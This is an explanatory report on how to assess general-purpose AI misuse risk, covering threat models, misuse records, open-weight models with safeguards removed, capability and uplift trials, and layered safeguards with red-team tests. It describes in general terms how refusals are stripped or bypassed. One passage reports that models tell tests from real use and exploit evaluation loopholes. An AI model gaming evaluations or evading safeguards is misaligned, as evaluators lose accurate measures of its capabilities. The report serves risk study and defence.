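# Assessing the misuse risk of general-purpose AI: how far capabilities, safeguards, open-weight access, misuse and societal resilience can be judged separately

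## Setting out who might misuse the model, and reading the record of misuse

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, and some people may use it to commit fraud, break into computer networks or cause other harm. To judge that risk, assessors consider who might misuse the model, what it can do, which safeguards restrain it (such as training it to refuse harmful requests), whether anyone can download it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They can study each of these by itself, though the answer to one often depends on another.

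### Writing the threat model

Before evaluators can test an AI model for misuse, they have to specify the misuse in a threat model. A threat model describes an actor, the actor's goal, the steps needed to reach it, which of those steps stop most people, and where an AI model could help.

Suppose a small fraud crew wants a company's finance staff to pay a false invoice. The crew has to pick a company, learn who approves payments there, write messages that pass for a supplier's, get somebody to pay, and move the money before the bank reverses the transfer. The assessor writes down the crew's size, skills, budget and patience, along with its goal and the five steps, and then asks how many such crews would complete each step unaided.

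The answers matter because the crew's chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each step. In an invented example, the crew has a 90% chance of clearing the first step, then 80%, 90%, 50% and 10% for the rest, each given that it has cleared the ones before. Its chance of finishing is about 3.2%. A language model that makes the messages flawless, raising the third figure from 90% to 100%, would increase that chance to 3.6%. Advice that raised the last figure from 10% to 30% would triple it, to 9.7%. So a model can be very good at a step and add almost nothing to the risk if that step was stopping few people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses the term "bottleneck capabilities" for those that most directly decide whether a harm can happen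 at all.

More serious harms have to be analysed in the same way, but with worse data. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* splits bioterrorism into stages with six parameters, including the number of actors with both resources and intent, their technical and operational success rates, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Where a stage has no precedent, the report borrows rates from comparable events in other fields. It also uses case studies, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists. Readers can identify the weakest numbers in the resulting estimate and dispute them, which is most of what can be expected of it.

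Analysts can divide a harm into stages only after somebody has thought of it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts of catastrophic AI risk are stuck before that point, because they cannot put probabilities on events missing from their list. They propose pairing deliberately invented scenarios with underwriters' estimates. Cybersecurity has older tools, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into seven stages, and MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of tactics drawn from real incidents. Both organise what attackers have already done. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this is better suited to investigating a breach than to deciding whether to release a model, where the worry is about people who have not yet acted.

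Zhang proposes that developers describe the actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time. Current practice falls short of this. Zhang collected every description of an actor in the safety policies of twelve frontier developers, as they stood in April 2026, for two areas: cyberattack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic gave the most concrete description, of a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies relied on labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor in either area. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two large developers of open-weight models (whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download), have largely published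 no such descriptions.

This vagueness affects testing. Zhang asks whether an evaluator should count a success when any of 100 attempts works, or only when one of the first five does. The answer depends on how much time and money the imagined actor can spend.

### Four tiers of actor, and what passes between them

Tse and colleagues sort actors by what they can do to a model whose weights are public:

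- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made software and bypasses that others have published.
- **Skilled developers** have a single machine's worth of computing and use public tools for fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.
- **Professional teams** can retrain the whole model, edit it, and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing on the scale of a developer's own team.

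Tse and colleagues warn against assessing each tier by itself and adding up the results. They hold that the interaction between tiers matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered copy, which an ordinary user can then download without knowing how to alter a model. The accessible capability of the lowest tier (what such a person can get in practice) therefore depends on whether anyone in the tiers above shares such a copy, out of generosity or malice. An assessor may be right that ordinary users cannot remove the safeguards themselves and still misjudge the risk.

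Downloading an altered model does not give someone a laboratory, money or practical skill. Running the very largest open-weight models also takes substantial computing power, so Tse and colleagues place the risk from frontier releases mainly with well-resourced actors. This is a little at odds with their point about downloads, but the two are consistent if ordinary users can run the smaller altered models themselves and need somebody else to host the larger ones.

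The tiers also omit skill at causing the harm, because they rank people only by skill with AI. They class a virologist who has never trained a model as an ordinary user, though that person is far more worrying than a gifted programmer who knows no biology. Zhang's attributes separate domain knowledge from technical sophistication, and a usable threat model needs both.

An assessor can do much of this work without knowing anything about the model. Who wants to cause a given harm, what steps it would take, and where earlier attempts failed are questions about people and history, so an assessor can answer them once and reuse the answers for many releases. Judging where a model would help requires evidence of its capabilities, and judging who could get that help requires knowing whether the weights are public and what safeguards are in place.

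### What developers report

Evidence of actual misuse comes primarily from the companies that run the models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code. Its next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026.

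The five biology cases in the September report drew the most attention, and they reward a slow reading. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, gives the details:

- An automated filter blocked a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a military research institute, though the application described the researchers as civilians.
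- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu. Filters kept this person off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help.
- A customer of an anonymous reseller had a Claude model prepare a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter did not block it.
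- Two researchers worked on the computational design of venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes.

Assessments normally define misuse as deliberate use to cause harm, and these well-documented cases of worrying use do not establish that intent. Anthropic identified the people as working scientists and said that it could not assert that they meant harm. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company called the cases evidence of capability and said they could not show that anyone would use that capability for a weapon. The cases can still inform a threat model, because they show that people attached to advanced biological programmes want access to frontier models and will go to some trouble to get it.

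The cases in Anthropic's report cannot show how often misuse occurs, because the company chose them as the most notable and novel it had found. It also reviewed 30 days of activity and counted about 35 research efforts of possible concern, but looked only at institutions in states it regards as adversaries, and most of the work was civilian science. Multiplying 35 by twelve would therefore not give a valid annual figure for biological misuse. The count of 832 cyber accounts has a similar limit. If it doubled next year, the cause might be more attackers or a larger investigations team.

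Even the number of accounts involved in misuse may not match the number of people. The reseller's account in the orthopoxvirus case served more than a dozen customers, while the operator in the chikungunya case came back under new identities after the ban.

Still, nobody else has evidence of this kind. Anthropic writes in the report, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that providers have information about real use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". This is also a reason for care, because outsiders cannot check how providers select the evidence.

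### Evidence from outside the developers

Incident databases are not an independent check. The AI Incident Database, for instance, gathers reports of harm involving AI, largely from the press, so it holds what journalists, courts and companies have already made public. Sources can also share data directly, as when Anthropic supplied some of its findings on the 832 accounts to Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Agreement between those two sources is therefore not independent confirmation.

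Fieldwork is slower and reaches different people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, held in summer 2025 and early 2026. They described using major AI systems since 2023 for weapons, tactics and the group's own security. These accounts are recollections, and they don't show how the group would have fared without AI. But they describe years of use inside a violent organisation, which came to light through interviews with its former members.

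*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, is more sceptical. It argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That history is a reason to be wary of threat models full of exotic plots. It is less reassuring about chatbots, which are now cheap and accessible too, and the Boko Haram interviews fit the pattern rather well.

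A third approach is to scan the internet for computers running open-weight models. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched with the scanning company Censys for computers running Ollama, a free program for running such models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some owners change this, on purpose or by accident, and anyone on the internet can then reach the model. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning produced 7.23 million observations of 175,108 distinct hosts in 130 countries.

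Of those hosts, 36% appeared only once. Hosts with more than 100 observations were just 13% of the total but accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, and SentinelLABS puts the persistent core at about 23,000 hosts. Nearly half of all hosts advertised the ability to call tools, meaning that the model could run code or operate other software. The models were mostly small. The most common size band, 8 to 14 billion parameters, covered 26% of hosts, and smaller bands were nearly as common.

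The scan gives two different measures of harmful purpose. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, whose standing instructions followed a standard "uncensored" template. It calls this a lower bound because many instructions were hidden from the scan. A Reuters report carried by Newsmax says that the researchers could read the standing instructions for roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. Neither figure counts harmful acts, because the scan recorded how machines were set up and not what people asked of them.

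The scan also misses the people an assessor fears most, because it cannot detect anyone who keeps the default setting, and a careful criminal has every reason to keep it. The study does show that there are unguarded computers that strangers could use. This matters for the tiers, since a person without the hardware to run a model may find someone else's machine already running it.

### Counting the altered models

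Journalists and researchers have also counted open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed, and the totals differ a good deal. In May 2026 a Financial Times investigation, republished as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reported more than 3,500 models made with one tool and 13 million downloads of them. Both figures came from the tool's developer. The same month an NPR piece, carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, found over 6,000 models altered by one technique on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024. By October a single search term on the site returned more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In an interview that month, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to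 reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper used a wider set of keywords and put the number at 15,000.

Most of the spread comes from what each person searched for and when. The growth since 2024 is probably real, but these are counts of files, and one popular model can have dozens of altered versions that differ in size or format. Downloads are no better for counting people, because one enthusiast or automated system can account for many of them.

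Most importantly, the download counts measure availability and don't distinguish harmless users from malicious ones. NPR's interviewees mentioned legitimate uses, including security research and simulated attacks for police training. NPR's evidence of misuse was anecdotal: people on X who said they made pornography, a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a recommendation on a cybercrime forum.

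The counts show that people routinely pass altered models down from one tier to the next. In the threat model, removing the safeguards therefore no longer belongs among the steps that stop most people, at least for models that someone has already altered. (The section on published weights covers how long safeguards might last after a release.) The counts don't measure whether the altered models can do anything dangerous.

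### Why the record follows access

The main difficulty with all this evidence is that nobody monitors a model once it has been downloaded, whereas providers monitor the models they host. According to CBS News, Anthropic could disclose the biology cases partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. If the same scientists had used an open-weight model on their own machines, there would have been no filter to flag their requests, no account to ban, and most likely no report.

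The number of recorded cases is the number of actual cases multiplied by the chance that somebody notices and publishes a case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 cases of misuse on hosted models and 400 on downloaded ones, and that 20% of the hosted cases and 1% of the downloaded ones are noticed and published. The record then shows 20 hosted cases and 4 downloaded ones. A reader would conclude that misuse is five times as common on hosted models, when it is actually four times as common on downloaded ones.

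Trends mislead in the same way. If a provider tightens its safeguards and half of its 100 misusers switch to downloaded models, the number of recorded cases falls from 24 to about 14 or 15, even though misuse has not fallen. The documented chikungunya case suggests that such switching occurs. When Claude rejected requests, the intermediary platform automatically sent them to other models with looser safeguards. Nobody outside such platforms knows how common this is.

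None of this shows that misuse of downloaded models is widespread. The invented figure of 400 could as well be 10, and the record would look much the same. Because the data is missing, the record supports neither the claim that open-weight models must be safe because the reports are all about hosted ones, nor the claim that widespread misuse is going unreported.

Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly hosted copies of a model, sharing incident warnings between organisations, and using misuse of comparable hosted models as a proxy for misuse of downloaded ones. They grant that these are partial repairs and do not close the gap. The proxy seems the weakest, because it assumes that people who misuse downloaded models resemble those who misuse hosted ones, and anyone who picks a downloaded model to avoid being watched differs in the respect that matters.

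### What a short record can rule out

The bias is weaker for harms such as mass-casualty attacks, which get noticed whichever model the attacker used, although investigators may never learn that AI had a part in them. The absence of such attacks is therefore some evidence about how often they occur. If attacks came at random at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years would be e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. Three years without an attack therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above roughly one a year. For a model that has been available for six months, the limit is about six a year.

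That is a weak constraint when one event in twenty years would be a catastrophe. It is still evidence against the strongest claims, such as that existing models have already put mass killing within reach of large numbers of willing people. We can infer little from it about the next model, because the calculation assumes a steady rate, which a more capable model might change.

When the record of misuse is thin, researchers can also commit to predictions about the first serious case. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper and several co-authors published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to such an event. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Casper told Harvard Gazette that the paper counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths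 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the first one to involve either an open-weight model or a hosted frontier model with poor safeguards, and sees credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now".

Zhang compares describing the actors in advance to the analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial. The predictions work in a similar way, by stopping everyone, including the authors, from deciding after the event that they had expected it all along. A first major attack carried out with a well-safeguarded hosted model would count directly against Casper's expectation.

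For this test to work, somebody has to set the standard for adequate safeguards before an attack, because any hosted model that helped will look poorly safeguarded afterwards. If the attacker ran a model offline, investigators may have no logs and no way to identify it unless they recover the machine. Some of what Casper said in the interview also can't be proved wrong, such as "Something's eventually going to happen," which gives no date. His forecast that an open-weight model might match the cyber capabilities of two leading hosted models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by around Christmas 2026 is more useful, since anyone with a suitable set of tests can check it in January 2027.

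## Measuring what the model can do without its safeguards

Once evaluators have a threat model, they can test whether an AI model would help with the steps that stop most people. They want to measure its capability, meaning what it can do when someone competent tries to get its best performance and no safeguard interferes. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so evaluators try to remove the refusals before testing.

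Many hosted models run alongside classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. A developer can switch these off for testers. Refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model itself. To test the model without it, evaluators need a version that the developer has trained not to refuse.

Testing a model with its safeguards on makes a low score hard to interpret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored several models on a virology design task and counted every refusal as zero. That is a fair measure of what a customer would get, but a low score could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it had the knowledge and its safeguards held. A model that has the knowledge becomes dangerous as soon as somebody gets past its safeguards.

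*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether a model can be misused. Evaluators try to misuse the model, without causing real harm, and see how far they get. They do this without safeguards to find out whether the model has a dangerous capability, and with safeguards to find out whether they hold. The company adds safeguards against misuse only if the test without them reveals a dangerous capability.

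### From threat model to threshold

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work through a threat model in which a criminal uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. The evaluators first choose tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a sealed copy of some software. Mougan and colleagues want the tasks to resemble real conditions, be relevant to the harm in question, meet ordinary standards of measurement and register changes in performance, which a test that every model passes or every model fails can't do.

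The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance through the wording of requests, software tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) show in *LabBench* how much results can depend on it. Their company, Gamow Labs, took 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics records and had five AI agents (models set up to use tools and work through several steps) choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. But one-sentence hints brought out relevant knowledge that the agents had not used unprompted, so an evaluator who stopped at the first result would have underestimated them. An experienced biologist could supply such hints, but a novice probably wouldn't know what to hint at.

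A model's score usually has to be compared with human scores, and what "better than experts" means depends on how the experts worked. On most of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and their own colleagues. Virologists in a weapons programme would have more time and could work together.

Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold. Shah and colleagues define a level of capability at which misuse could occur, then pick a measurable score to represent it. This is the weakest of the four steps, because no formula converts performance on a set of tasks into what people could do with the model in the world.

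### Evidence from weak to strong

Knowledge tests are the weakest evidence and cheap enough to run on every new model. A widely used one, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Such tests also wear out. The researchers behind *LABBench2* (2026) assembled more than 1,900 harder tasks because models had come near the ceiling on parts of its predecessor, LAB-Bench. (Gamow Labs' LabBench is a different test again.)

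A knowledge test is most useful when the model fails it. Mougan and colleagues point out that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one, whereas success is only weak evidence of danger. They recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones when the early results are no longer reassuring.

Practical task suites make the model do some of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which major AI firms use, sets agents tasks that need both biology and software skills, and leading models perform as well as or better than the experts who attempted them. The researchers also checked one result in a laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA.

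Simulated attacks provide stronger evidence still, and they are easiest to arrange in cybersecurity because software in a sealed environment behaves much as it does outside. Mougan and colleagues compare three sets of tests that partly simulate attacks. HonestCyberEval gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so success on it proves little. BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most to run. An equivalent simulation in biology has to stop before anyone makes a pathogen, so evaluators grade written plans or use harmless stand-ins.

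Trials with human participants are the strongest evidence because they directly measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI models. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

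That is a large effect, but nobody in the study had to keep cells alive.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far to put novices in a real laboratory. Earlier public studies of this kind had at most ten participants or were short. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

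Participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as the product. They received goals, an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instruction in how to do the tasks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before participants began, the team registered its main measure of success, which was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

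Four of the 77 people with access to models managed this (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no significant benefit, but the data are consistent with anything from a large handicap to a large benefit. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the top of that interval would put the rate with models at about 17%.

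The interval is wide because almost all participants failed. When planning the trial, the team had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, taken before they saw the results. Their average forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

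Results on individual tasks and steps tended to favour the group with AI help. In cell culture, 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, 21 were reached by more of the assisted group than of the others. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that was not in their original plan. They pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a single typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

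The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, both of which a determined person would do. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

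The trial is evidence against the idea that a model's high score on a virology test means a beginner could use it to make a virus. A co-author, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says the trial also gives future researchers a baseline for what novices can do unaided, which had been a major point of disagreement.

### What the date limits

The participants used models from the middle of 2025 and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. How far the result applies to models from late 2026 depends on why people failed. Better models may change little if participants lacked manual skill and the ability to recognise healthy cells, since both are hard to learn from text, but they could change a lot if people failed because the models gave them bad advice.

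Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. The models also often produced wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that only 29 people in the assisted group had begun their last attempt at the cloning task with a combination of DNA fragments and a method that could have worked. The original analysis had credited 56 with requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong fragments and then used those. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the 56. The lower figure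 had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

The 29 may also have been better in the laboratory than the rest, so 41% probably overestimates how well a typical novice would do with good advice. Still, bad advice now explains a good part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. That is a reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated with these models, but we don't know how much more.

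Nobody has yet published such a repeat. The closest is a small trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested whether a pre-release version of the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better than Kimi K3, a model already available. Experts drew up 14 indicators for marking the plans. Participants did no laboratory work, so the trial didn't test whether they could have carried out the plans. It also compared the models only with each other, so it didn't measure how much either helps over the internet alone. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

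For now, the best laboratory evidence is more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for laboratory work and may also depend on the user's expertise. The effect of expertise is hard to check. METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. The trial of 153 novices does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

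### If-then rules and the argument from inability

Developers use these measurements in what are often called if-then commitments, which require them to have certain safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's version, in which the company also forecasts when a model will cross a threshold so that it can prepare in time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary. The case for if-then commitments is that they avoid needless restrictions on weak models and that developers make them before seeing test results that might be expensive to act on.

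A model below the threshold needs no safeguards against that misuse because it cannot do the harm. Shah and colleagues call this argument an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. When an inability case works, it is the best argument a developer can have, because it holds whoever gets access and whatever happens to the safeguards. It would therefore cover a model whose weights are public as well as a hosted one.

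An inability argument has three premises: the harm requires a certain capability, the tests would have revealed that capability, and the tests did not reveal it. Each premise can fail, because the threat model may omit an easier route to the same harm, the evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or a small sample may have hidden a real effect. The laboratory trial gives some support to an inability argument about novices using mid-2025 models, but an assessor who quoted only "no significant difference" would be hiding the possibility that the sample was too small to show a real effect.

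METR describes how it has become harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Until recently, developers could help rule out a danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so developers need evidence that takes longer and costs more to gather. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

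Developers have therefore started adding safeguards when test results are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that added precautions that year. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials had shown notable uplift for novices on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3.

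"We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker statement than "the model has crossed the threshold", and readers of a developer's announcement should check which one it makes. A developer that acts on the weaker statement adds safeguards unless someone can show that the danger is absent, whereas originally it added them only once someone had shown the danger. The change seems sensible when the harm could be very large and the tests are this slow, but the safeguards may block legitimate scientists' questions because of a danger nobody has demonstrated.

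METR recommends that developers build safeguards well before they need them. Classifiers for dangerous science probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited until a trial showed its model was dangerous would have no safeguards ready. Using them early also gives the company time to reduce the number of harmless questions its model refuses.

### Whether capability belongs to the model alone

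In the results above, the same model does better or worse depending on who uses it and with what tools. That variation makes it doubtful that a model has a single level of capability to measure, as all this assumes.

Results depend heavily on the user. Novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, about half of what the latest models score alone. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the novices had older models. But Zhang and colleagues found that even with models from the same period, a model alone often did better than a novice using one. METR points out that a human trial measures the model and its users' skill together, and may underestimate what the model could do for people who had learnt to use it. Using the model more is not enough, since the heavier users in the laboratory trial did no better at cell culture.

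A general-purpose model's capability in biology also depends partly on which other programs exist at the time. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* looks at agents that can operate specialised biological AI models for a user. Using these models used to require skills that few novices have. An agent that runs them gives novices access and lets experts test many more designs.

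The computing budget also affects the result of a capability test. For example, if a hypothetical model succeeds at a hacking task in 3% of attempts, each independent of the others, an evaluator who allows five attempts has a 14% chance of seeing at least one success, while one who allows 100 has a 95% chance. Whether the model is reported as able to do the task therefore depends mostly on the evaluator's budget. Extra attempts help an attacker most when he can tell at once that one has worked, as in hacking. In biology, he might need weeks in a laboratory to find out.

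Further training can make a model more capable after it has been tested. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. The developer can keep using these techniques after release, and so can anyone who has the weights, including people who mean harm.

The most awkward difficulty is that the test itself can change the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole can inflate a score, while a model that recognises a test and behaves differently may score too low. The second error is more dangerous because evaluators would conclude that the model can't do something it can. Making tests resemble ordinary use should help. Long trials with human participants are probably less exposed to the problem, since a beginner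 asking why her cells have died looks much like an ordinary user.

The objection is right that a capability score means little without the conditions of the test, but evaluators can still measure capability usefully. They can test the model with skilled users, good tools and a large budget, at least matching what the most able actor in the threat model could obtain. If the model still fails in a sound test, weaker actors should fail with it too. The measurement therefore depends on the threat model, because somebody has to decide who the most able actor is. Evaluators switch off the released product's safeguards so that the measurement doesn't depend on them.

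### Margins, stated effort and re-testing

Evaluators can allow for capabilities they failed to bring out by setting their threshold below the score they consider dangerous. If they think a model becomes dangerous at 70% on some set of tasks, and that outsiders might get 15 points more out of it than they did, they should set the threshold at 55%. (The numbers are again invented.) They have to guess the size of this margin from past experience, so a new technique can raise scores by more than they allowed for. A wide margin also restricts more harmless models. When models already score near the top of a test, there is no room for a margin, and evaluators need a harder test.

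Whatever margin they choose, evaluators should report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were off, which tools it had, how many attempts they made, how much computing they used and what further training they gave the model. Hong and colleagues set a good standard in their laboratory trial, listing the models, the hours of access, the training given to participants and how much participants used the models. They also disclose that 40% of the assisted group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. With these details, readers who think real attackers would do better can say why, which they could not do if evaluators reported only that they found no dangerous capability.

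The result also needs an expiry date. Evaluators should repeat the tests after any change that could matter, such as further training, new tools, a larger computing budget or a better method of elicitation. They can't run a long human trial each time. METR proposes running one about twice a year, covering several models at once, to check whether the cheaper tests done at every release are still predictive. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

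METR limits this proposal to releases that a developer can reverse to at least a meaningful degree. If a trial in March shows that a model released in January was more dangerous than anyone thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

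## Testing the safeguards of a hosted model

A developer can tighten a hosted model's safeguards at any time, so it needs to know how well the current ones work. Testers switch the safeguards on, try to get harmful help from the model, and record how much effort it takes. They also have to count how often the safeguards block legitimate questions, because a model that refused everything would pass any test of resistance to misuse.

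### The layers a request meets

Every safeguard has weaknesses, so developers use several at once, which *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence in depth. Suppose a criminal wants a hosted model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Someone trying to misuse a hosted model first needs an account. Account checks mainly deter people who can't risk being identified, and they let a developer offer more to customers it has vetted. They do little against someone who buys access through a reseller, as a customer did in the orthopoxvirus case.

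His request then goes through an input filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage filter. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. It passes anything related to cyberattacks to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Input filters catch people who ask openly or reuse known tricks. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long automated tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

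If the filter lets the request through, the model itself may refuse. Refusal training is enough to stop a casual user who gives up after one attempt, but some malicious requests still get through. With the other safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a coding test.

Output filters check what the model writes, so they can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. They matter most against people who are skilled at disguising harmful requests.

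A criminal might spread the work over weeks, so that no single conversation looks alarming. Only monitoring across conversations can catch this, and it requires records of past conversations. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for models of this class.

When investigators find misuse, the developer can ban the account and patch the weakness. A ban hinders an amateur more than an organised group, which can open new accounts, as the operator in the chikungunya case did. Patching the weakness hinders everyone who relied on it.

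### What an attack exercise can establish

In an attack exercise, often called red teaming, experts try to defeat the safeguards before criminals do. Anthropic hired two companies to attack Fable 5.1's protections against cyber misuse:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone.
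- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could have used as a weapon.

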